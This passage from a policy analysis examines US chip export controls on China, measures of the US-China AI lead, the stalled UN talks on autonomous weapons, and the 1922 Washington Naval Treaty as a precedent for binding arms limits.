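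Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, proposes parallel safety work, in which each country makes its own systems safer while the other does the same. The planned exchange on testing comes closest to this. Parallel work avoids most of the bargaining problem because neither side has to accept a share or a ceiling, and a government has reason to use an effective method for detecting dangerous behaviour even if its rival does not.

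Sharing test methods still has limits. Some tests, especially those for hacking or weapons design, show what a model can do, so each side will hold back the methods that reveal the most about its best systems. Testing also takes time, and a company that fears losing its lead may cut a three-month safety review to three weeks even if it knows how to do the longer one. Better shared methods would make each week of testing more useful, but the number of weeks would still depend on competition.

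## US chip export controls and the measured lead

The United States has slowed Chinese AI development without any agreement with China. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls legally bind the companies that sell American technology. They give the leading country part of what it might seek from a treaty, a slower rival, without requiring it to slow down in return.

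### What the controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad export controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. In December 2024 BIS changed the rules on chips and chipmaking machines again and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

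In its final days the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide and to export some advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed some sales of advanced chips to China. Its policy had been to presume denial of licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS considers each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 on its measure of processing performance and meets a limit on memory bandwidth. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter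 must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders.

Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000. The United States set this fixed ratio alone. The ratio understates the American advantage because it applies to each chip separately, and American companies can also buy better chips that China cannot.

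Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they legally obtained up to a quarter of their computing power by remotely accessing Nvidia chips abroad, most notably in Malaysia. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule against this, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. The rule took effect four days later.

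The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) describes a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million, or about 570 chips at the performance limit of the H200 rule. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule restricts frontier training without affecting small customers. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

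Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so the effect on Chinese computing power is still unknown. It will also depend on enforcement. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. On 23 November the Commerce Department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and on six other Southeast Asian entities. The department had delayed the restrictions for months, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of the controls by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China.

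### Measuring the lead

The lead that these rules protect looks very different depending on the measure. Chinese models are fairly close to American ones. Brookings puts the best of them "several months or more" behind, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, estimates about eight months.

The gap in installed compute is wider. Fist and colleagues, whose proposals come mostly from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimate that American companies have access to about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. That count is by location, so it misses whatever compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

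*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on each Horinger building and worked out how much computing hardware it could cool. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, and three of those were running.

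Cottier and Bye then assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gave about 113,000 chips, with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the 2022 chip commonly used as a unit of compute. By this estimate, Horinger has roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute. The estimate for Horinger is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if the estimate for that site is right. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. The comparison is also weak evidence about national totals, since a country could spread its chips over many medium-sized sites, though a single large site makes it easier to train one very large model.

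The gap is widest in chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output would provide as much compute as 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's as much as 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's best current chip does about half the arithmetic of an H100, which puts it around four years behind. The gap is smaller when price is taken into account. Per dollar, Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's chip, and the two may be equal in memory speed.

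Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Much of its production still depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent of Nvidia's compute.

China does better in electricity and adoption. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, including data centres that do little AI work. China's most popular chatbot, ByteDance's Doubao, has 345 million monthly users. Adoption has no agreed measure, because user counts do not show how much useful work the models do. Anthropic, which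 makes the Claude models, writes that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open models than closed frontier ones, but that China could offset weaker models by adopting them faster.

### Why the estimates differ

| What is compared | American lead | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best models | About 8 months | Fist and colleagues |
| Compute that companies can use | About 10 times | Fist and colleagues |
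| Colossus 2 and Horinger | About 14 times | Cottier and Bye |
| All data-centre capacity | About 2.3 times | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | About 25 times | Epoch AI |
| Performance of Huawei's best chip | About 4 years | Epoch AI |

The US lead in AI models is smaller than its lead in chips. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China. They give four reasons why American companies have only ten times as much available: licensed sales of chips such as the H200, smuggling, foreign factories that may make chips for Chinese front companies, and rented compute. The White House has said that Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, was trained on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand.

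Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of better American ones. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that stopping unauthorised distillation would add about seven months to the American lead.

Better training methods shrink the gap further. Fist and colleagues suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability may fall tenfold every year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about a year, and one with a hundredth in about two years. The calculation is rough because companies also need compute for experiments and serving customers. But it shows how a developer can have ten times the compute of a rival and lead by only eight months, especially if distillation helps the follower.

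Most claims of a long US lead in AI models are forecasts. Anthropic writes that the United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if it closed the gaps in its export controls and curbed distillation. Fist and colleagues think the lead could exceed two years with similar measures plus better protection against theft and faster data-centre construction. Both figures describe a possible future lead, so they don't contradict an estimate that the current lead is several months.

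Some of the people who estimate the gap have a stake in it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had less compute. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But Huawei has chips to sell, and Beijing would like Washington to think the controls are futile. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have said the opposite. Anthropic quotes one, at a Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". This is more convincing than Huawei's claim because the executive was admitting a weakness, although the remark could also be a plea for more chips.

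The export controls account for only part of the gap. Brookings also attributes China's shortage of compute to a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies together plan to spend about $650 billion in one year.

### How controls change the bargaining

A leading power needs a treaty less if it can hold its rival back by itself. Rhodium forecasts that if Washington enforced its chip export controls strictly, the United States would have 12 times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 it would have 17 times as much if Chinese chip production grew slowly, or 5 times as much if it grew quickly. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent compute through American cloud companies, those 2030 figures would fall to 5 and 3 times.

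In the earlier bargaining example, each side compares a treaty with the share of compute it expects without one, and these ratios can be converted into such shares. Under strict controls, a pessimist about Chinese chipmaking would expect China to have about 6 percent of the two countries' combined compute in 2030, and an optimist would expect 17 percent. Under the looser policy, the forecasts are 17 and 25 percent. Strict controls would lower the share that China could demand. But if Washington is the pessimist and Beijing the optimist, they would also widen the disagreement from 8 points to 11, and the two sides' shared fear of the race would have to outweigh that gap for them to agree on a treaty.

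In Powell's model, a deal fails when the follower's prospects are likely to improve too much while it lasts. If the United States kept its chip controls during a pause, China would gain ground more slowly, and Washington would have less reason to fear signing. But Beijing would be accepting a limit on its AI models while the United States kept restricting the chips China would need if the pause collapsed.

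This gives China a reason to see safety rules as an attempt to contain it, and official American texts support that suspicion. The H200 rule cites the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority" and says its conditions are intended to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The American case for slowing down can sound similar. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls hold that if AI is dangerous enough to justify limiting the pace of frontier development, the United States can risk such limits only if China slows down too, which calls for the tightest possible export controls.

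That position can be sincere. A government that fears both AI and China would want to slow its own companies and hold back Chinese ones. But a Chinese official cannot easily distinguish this from using safety as a pretext to keep China behind, because both lead to the same export rules. A US offer to limit American models would be better evidence of sincerity than any statement about risk.

Restrictions also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others argue that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, also warned that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control.

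China launched its main industrial programmes for chips years before the controls began in 2022, as Anthropic points out, and might have continued them even with unlimited access to Nvidia's products. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI expects China to lack its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, until after 2030. On this evidence, the controls will probably hold China back for the rest of the decade, even if they make it more determined. They will matter less once China can make competitive chips, so the United States can gain the most by trading them away while they still work.

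### Whether a wider lead makes restraint easier

Supporters of tighter controls argue that a leader with a comfortable margin can be careful without falling behind. If Chinese companies kept working at the same pace, a six-month pause by American companies would reduce an eight-month lead to two months, but a 24-month lead only to 18. Anthropic adds that a close race would pressure companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. Fist and colleagues expect a wider lead to allow more time for safety work and give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

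The argument about time is sound, but it concerns a slowdown that the leader can start and end at will, without a binding rule or the follower's participation. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, by the foreign policy scholar Hal Brands, argues that the United States would need to secure reciprocal restraint from China if it slowed down. The lead may also be less secure than it looks. Fist and colleagues concede that even a two-year lead would be fragile, because China could steal the weights of the best American model.

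A wide lead also does not make a government want to use it for safety, and a leader who feels safely ahead may see less need for a deal. Trump cited the size of the American lead as a reason not to work with China on AI, though a different president might draw the opposite conclusion.

Leverage is useful in a negotiation only if the side that holds it will give something up. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of crucial supply-chain materials. The exchange shows that Washington will relax chip controls in return for something it needs, though in this case it sought supplies rather than restraint in AI. It also shows that China has leverage of its own. Rhodium expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep the United States from committing fully to either strict or loose controls.

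### Putting the controls on the table

If the two governments negotiated over chips, China would probably first ask for chips newer than the H200 and an end to the new limits on renting compute. Its largest demand would be chipmaking equipment, especially the immersion lithography machines that Fist and colleagues call the most significant chokepoint still partly open to China. The United States would probably want a limit on frontier model training that it could verify, an end to smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and perhaps a ceiling on Chinese chip production. China would have to accept limits on its future development in exchange for goods that it believes it should already be free to buy.

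Washington could reverse some of its concessions much more easily than others. A cloud company can cut off access to a rented chip within minutes. A chip in a Chinese data centre will run for years whatever happens to the treaty, and a lithography machine can keep making chips, though it needs spare parts and maintenance. The number of chips exported also matters. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

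Delivering chips in instalments would reduce the risk but not remove it. Suppose the United States agreed to send those three million H200s over twelve months in return for a verified limit on training, and China broke the limit after three months. The United States could stop the remaining shipments, but China would keep 750,000 chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those chips would nearly match the computing power of Huawei's expected output for 2026. The threat to stop deliveries would also weaken with each instalment and disappear after the last.

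China would have its own reasons to doubt the bargain. American chip policy has changed repeatedly since January 2025, and a future president could reimpose whatever this one lifted. Congress may also take the decision away from the president. Fist and colleagues support a bill that would write the restrictions on the most advanced chips into law, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the controls to rented compute.

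Access to rented compute would be the easiest US concession to tie to Chinese compliance. The United States could restore access while inspectors were working in Chinese data centres and withdraw it the day China expelled them. The ability to withdraw access would make the offer safe for Washington but less valuable to Beijing, because Chinese companies would be training their best models on machines a foreign government could switch off.

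## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The United States and China have never negotiated a binding limit on AI with each other, but both take part in wider talks on autonomous weapons, which states have held at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026, the states agreed to start drafting an international instrument but put off deciding whether it would be a treaty or a non-binding text. The rules under discussion would not cap anyone's compute or slow the training of AI models, so the talks show how great powers treat binding rules when the general lead in AI is barely at stake.

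### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The working definition of an autonomous weapon in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that leads the talks, is one that identifies, selects and attacks a target without a human operator intervening in those steps. A weapon still counts if a person described the target beforehand. A drone whose pilot picks each target would not be autonomous, but one sent to patrol a valley and destroy any tank it recognises would be, even though an officer chose the valley and the type of target.

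The draft would prohibit the use of only those autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. For the rest, it calls for human judgement and control suited to the context. States should, for example, limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission by learning in the field. The draft sets no figures for these limits and provides for no inspections. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons and share its review methods only if it wished.

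### How one state can block a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. It has 128 parties and five protocols, the most recent being a 2003 protocol on explosives left behind after wars. The closest precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before armies relied on them. That ban is also narrow, covering only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and leaving armies free to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance.

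The parties decide by consensus and cannot resort to a majority vote, so a single objection can stop a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, describes an extreme case in which two annual CCW meetings in November 2026 ended without adopting an agenda because of a dispute over when observers could speak. The European Union, an observer, had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day.

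Even without this veto, a state could avoid being bound by a new rule, because each government chooses which protocols to join. The United States or Russia could let the others adopt a ban and then decline to ratify it. But a widely accepted ban would give critics a standard to judge them by, and it could keep allies that had joined from taking part in operations that used the banned weapons.

### From expert meetings to the November decision

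After informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, the parties set up the formal expert group. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Its 2023 mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text for three years without settling its legal status.

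In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The United States and Russia then weakened the document. On the last day of the experts' final session, in September 2026, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed a requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and another that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. References to ethics and to the design of the weapons also disappeared, although the group had provisionally agreed on both in its December draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots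 ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move to negotiations. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) lists the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The majority still had to bargain with these objectors in Geneva, because the CCW decides by consensus.

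*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the bargaining through the last night of the review conference. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the account of the outcome matches the news agencies' reports.

| Stage | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol by 2028 |
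| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", largely restating existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument including prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

By 2:00 the majority had already given up the promise of a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, so both were removed.

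The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The decision also leaves open what the instrument will prohibit, if anything. Because the consensus rule still applies, Russia or the United States can block a binding version in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. That fairly describes the procedure, since the experts now have to produce an instrument and not just elements of one, but no state has accepted an obligation.

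### What the American, Russian and pro-treaty papers ask for

A 2018 American working paper argued that autonomy could spare civilians, for example through munitions that are more accurate or that switch themselves off. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles that would have banned weapons incapable of lawful use and otherwise built on existing law. The United States also voted that year for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The 2026 resolution was more demanding, but American policy had changed too. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*) that Washington's position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States now prefers guidelines, arguing that humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war.

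Russia's position has hardly moved. In its 2024 working paper, Russia held that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that the country had seen no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with humanitarian law. The delegate agreed that humans must stay in control but wanted each state to decide how.

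Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. In a joint paper, they asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Their proposal would have built on the experts' text. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) notes that the proposal included no specific prohibitions. The pro-treaty states argue that existing law was not written for machines that make targeting decisions. Austria added that the law will weaken if each country interprets it for itself.

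The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The positions of France and Germany are unclear. Both joined a call in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report on the conference, lists them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

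### What China would ban

China seems to stand between the two camps. In 2018 it called for a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. The Guardian listed it among the countries willing to accept a new protocol in November 2026. How much China would give up depends on how it defines the weapons to be banned.

A 2022 Chinese working paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It lists five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons, which China first set out in 2018. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, and cannot be stopped once it has started. It also kills and maims regardless of the conditions, situation or target, and learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what humans expected. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long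 as humans can suspend it at any time and it complies with humanitarian law.

The paper does not explicitly say that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, but the list makes little sense otherwise, because if lethality alone were enough, the ban would cover every rifle. If all five are required, the ban would exclude nearly every weapon that the experts' definition covers.

| Hypothetical weapon | Autonomous under the experts' draft? | Unacceptable to China? |
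|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only when its pilot picks a target | No | No |
| Drone that hunts tanks by itself and obeys a recall signal | Yes | No, humans can stop it |
| The same drone without a recall signal | Yes | No, it attacks only tanks and does not learn |
| Unstoppable swarm that attacks anyone and teaches itself new tactics | Yes | Yes |

Few commanders would want the swarm, which could turn on their own troops, and the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore support its own ban and still build most of the autonomous weapons an army would want. In practice, its position is closer to the American one than the two countries' public stances suggest. A protocol based on the experts' definition would restrict China much more. In September, China's delegate called only for a "mutually acceptable mandate".

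### The A Coruña declaration

States also discuss military AI outside the UN, at a series of summits where no state has a veto and the texts are voluntary. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration of 20 principles. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China declined. The United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, while China had endorsed only the first.

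The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and risk assessment. States would share information about their national oversight only where this was consistent with their security. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even if these were not legally binding. Both explanations are general, and we can learn little about Beijing's motives from either.

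The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice governments face over military AI as a prisoners' dilemma. The Netherlands still signed the text, which was easy to do because it is voluntary.

### Whether a lead explains the refusals

If the lock-in explanation is right, the leader should resist a rule that would take away an advantage, and followers should welcome one that restrains the leader. American refusal and Chinese willingness seem at first to fit this. In a 2021 position paper, China urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, a request we would expect from a follower.

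A lead in AI cannot explain Russia's resistance, since Russia is well behind the United States and China yet obstructed the talks more than anyone. It is also hard to explain the American shift this way, because the United States was ahead in 2023, when it was proposing draft articles of its own. The draft rules would restrict certain uses equally for everyone, without fixing shares or freezing technology, and each state could still build better weapons within those limits. A state that expected to excel at the restricted uses would still lose something, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other top developers want more freedom to act, but leaders and followers both want that.

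Battlefield use explains more of the resistance to binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel have all recently fought wars in which AI or drones played a large part. The American military reportedly used a chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, and wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, a five-minute human review of each target would require 83 officers working at once. In September, American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement for such a review, among other provisions.

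Ukraine's position is harder to explain, because it depends on drones for survival but was still willing to accept a protocol. It may value its European partners' goodwill more than the freedom it would lose. Backing a treaty in November also carried little risk, because everyone expected Russia to object, which made a treaty unlikely. China's willingness is weaker evidence of real support for the same reason.

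The argument that existing law is sufficient is harder to accept at face value. If the law already requires everything necessary, states should lose little by writing it down, as the American draft of 2023 implied. Yet Russia would not accept even a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Specific rules take away a government's freedom to decide what a general rule requires, and the deletions both powers made in September protected that freedom. The legal argument is probably sincere in part, but it also helps states that want to avoid commitments.

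Software makes a ban hard to enforce. An update could let a drone that waits for its pilot act without waiting, and an enemy examining the wreckage might never know. This gives a cautious state reason to distrust any ban, and the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement has the same weakness. But neither Russia's statement in September nor the American case, as diplomats described it, depended on problems with inspection, and at A Coruña there was nothing to inspect. By Fearon's test, governments held back mainly by verification should be looking for ways to improve it, and neither power made that its aim in Geneva.

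Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate outside the CCW. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process, modelled on those that produced the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

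## The naval ratios of 1922 and Japan's withdrawal

Great powers have accepted binding limits on the weapons they valued most, including a limit that openly ranked some powers below others. On 6 February 1922, after a three-month conference in Washington, Japan signed a treaty that held its battle fleet to three-fifths the size of the American or the British one. The limit lasted until the end of 1936, when Japan's withdrawal took effect.

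### The limits

The treaty mainly covered capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers at the core of every large navy. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), defines new capital ships as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displace more than 10,000 tons or carry guns with a caliber above 8 inches. The tonnage limits for Britain, the United States and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3.

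| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Capital ship limit (tons) | Share of the American limit | Aircraft carrier limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The treaty set the same naval ceiling for Britain and the United States, and a fixed fraction of it for Japan. All five powers gave up their building programmes and, with a few exceptions, agreed not to start a new capital ship for ten years.

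Britain had the largest navy and accepted equality with the United States because it expected to lose its lead. The essays in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) describe a British government that feared both the American building programme and the cost of matching it. Britain had already cancelled three large warships on its own at the end of the First World War, hoping the United States would slow down too, but American construction continued.

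### Sixty percent or seventy

Japan's navy had long wanted 70 percent of American strength. Under the treaty's limits, that would have meant 367,500 tons instead of 315,000, a difference of one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

The gap between 60 and 70 percent mattered because both navies expected that, in a war, the American fleet would cross the Pacific and cut off Japanese trade. Japanese planners concluded from intelligence reports that the Americans would need at least a three-to-two advantage to attempt this. A Japanese fleet at 60 percent of American strength would leave the Americans with a five-to-three advantage, which was enough, but 70 percent would reduce it to ten to seven, just below what they needed. The historian Sadao Asada argues in his essay for Goldstein and Maurer that the two navies clashed over the ratio precisely because they shared a strategic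 doctrine.

The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, wanted to avoid arguing about what each country needed, so he proposed that everyone stop building and base the ratio on existing fleets, including the finished portion of ships under construction. He wrote in a State Department telegram of November 1921, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, that this measure put Japan "nearer 10–5 than 10–6". He therefore considered 60 percent generous to Japan, and thought a ratio based on national needs would restart the naval race.

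Hughes could hold firm partly because American codebreakers at Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau in New York were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. They learned that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were asking, as Nedved (2023) writes in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*. According to a U.S. Army history, they deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) is more reserved about the messages' value, noting that some translations arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already reported. Still, the decrypts helped the Americans bring Japan down to its minimum.

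Because the Americans knew how little Japan would accept, the two sides probably agreed sooner, though on terms close to Japan's minimum. Yardley told the story in a 1931 book that sold well abroad, which probably hurt the treaty's supporters in Tokyo.

### Why Japan signed

Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, had himself designed a plan for eight new battleships and eight battle cruisers. But Japan was in a post-war recession, and in February 1919 he told a parliamentary committee that it was "simply not up to" a race with the United States. A treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes. If Hughes's count was roughly right, 60 percent was more than Japan could expect to have after several years of racing. The United States and Japan agreed about who would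 win a race, so they did not have to reconcile two optimistic forecasts.

The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, drew the opposite conclusion from American industrial power. He argued that the United States could manage with a smaller fleet in peacetime because it could build warships quickly once a war began, while Japan needed its ships in advance. He also believed that a sovereign country was entitled to equality, so even 70 percent of American strength was a concession. The navy minister overruled him. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kato Kanji reportedly shouted, in tears, that his war with America had begun.

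At a meeting on 2 December 1921, Kato Tomosaburo asked Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, how he could justify the 60 percent ratio to the Japanese public, according to minutes reproduced in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936. He suggested that the United States stop adding to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and that Japan do the same on several of its own islands.

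Hughes had proposed a looser arrangement the day before. Under it, either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, but the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement. He eventually accepted a ban on new fortifications in the Pacific, except in Hawaii, as part of a package that included a political agreement on the region.

The ban compensated Japan for the lower ratio. Without strong bases in the western Pacific, an American fleet would arrive far from safe harbours and repair yards, so its five-to-three advantage would count for less. Asada concludes that the treaty left neither navy able to mount an offensive across the Pacific. Many American naval officers worried that the treaty left the Philippines exposed, but the United States gave up little it was likely to use. At the meeting Pell recorded, Admiral William Standley pointed out that the country had held the Philippines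 for 38 years without fortifying them.

The arms control analyst Bruce Berkowitz has argued that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because taxpayers would not have paid for a battleship race. John Maurer disputes this in Goldstein and Maurer. Before the conference, the British government was resigned to building at least eight new capital ships, and the American navy's leaders insisted on finishing their existing programme. Most participants expected, at best, a treaty that managed a build-up. Maurer's argument is more convincing, because two British attempts to negotiate a limit failed in 1919 even though budgets were already tight.

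### A limit without inspectors

The treaty named each ship that a country could keep. A country building a replacement had to tell the others when it laid the keel and give the ship's tonnage and main dimensions. Foreign officers had no right to visit shipyards, but capital ships were few, huge and usually built in the open, so spies and newspapers could check the declarations. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that it would soon hear of a new battleship "from one source or another". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought this hardly mattered. Ships also took years to complete, which gave rivals time to respond.

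The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained reservists in a crisis. Only inspectors could have checked such limits. Inspectors had done so in Germany after the war, but the victors had imposed those inspections on a defeated country.

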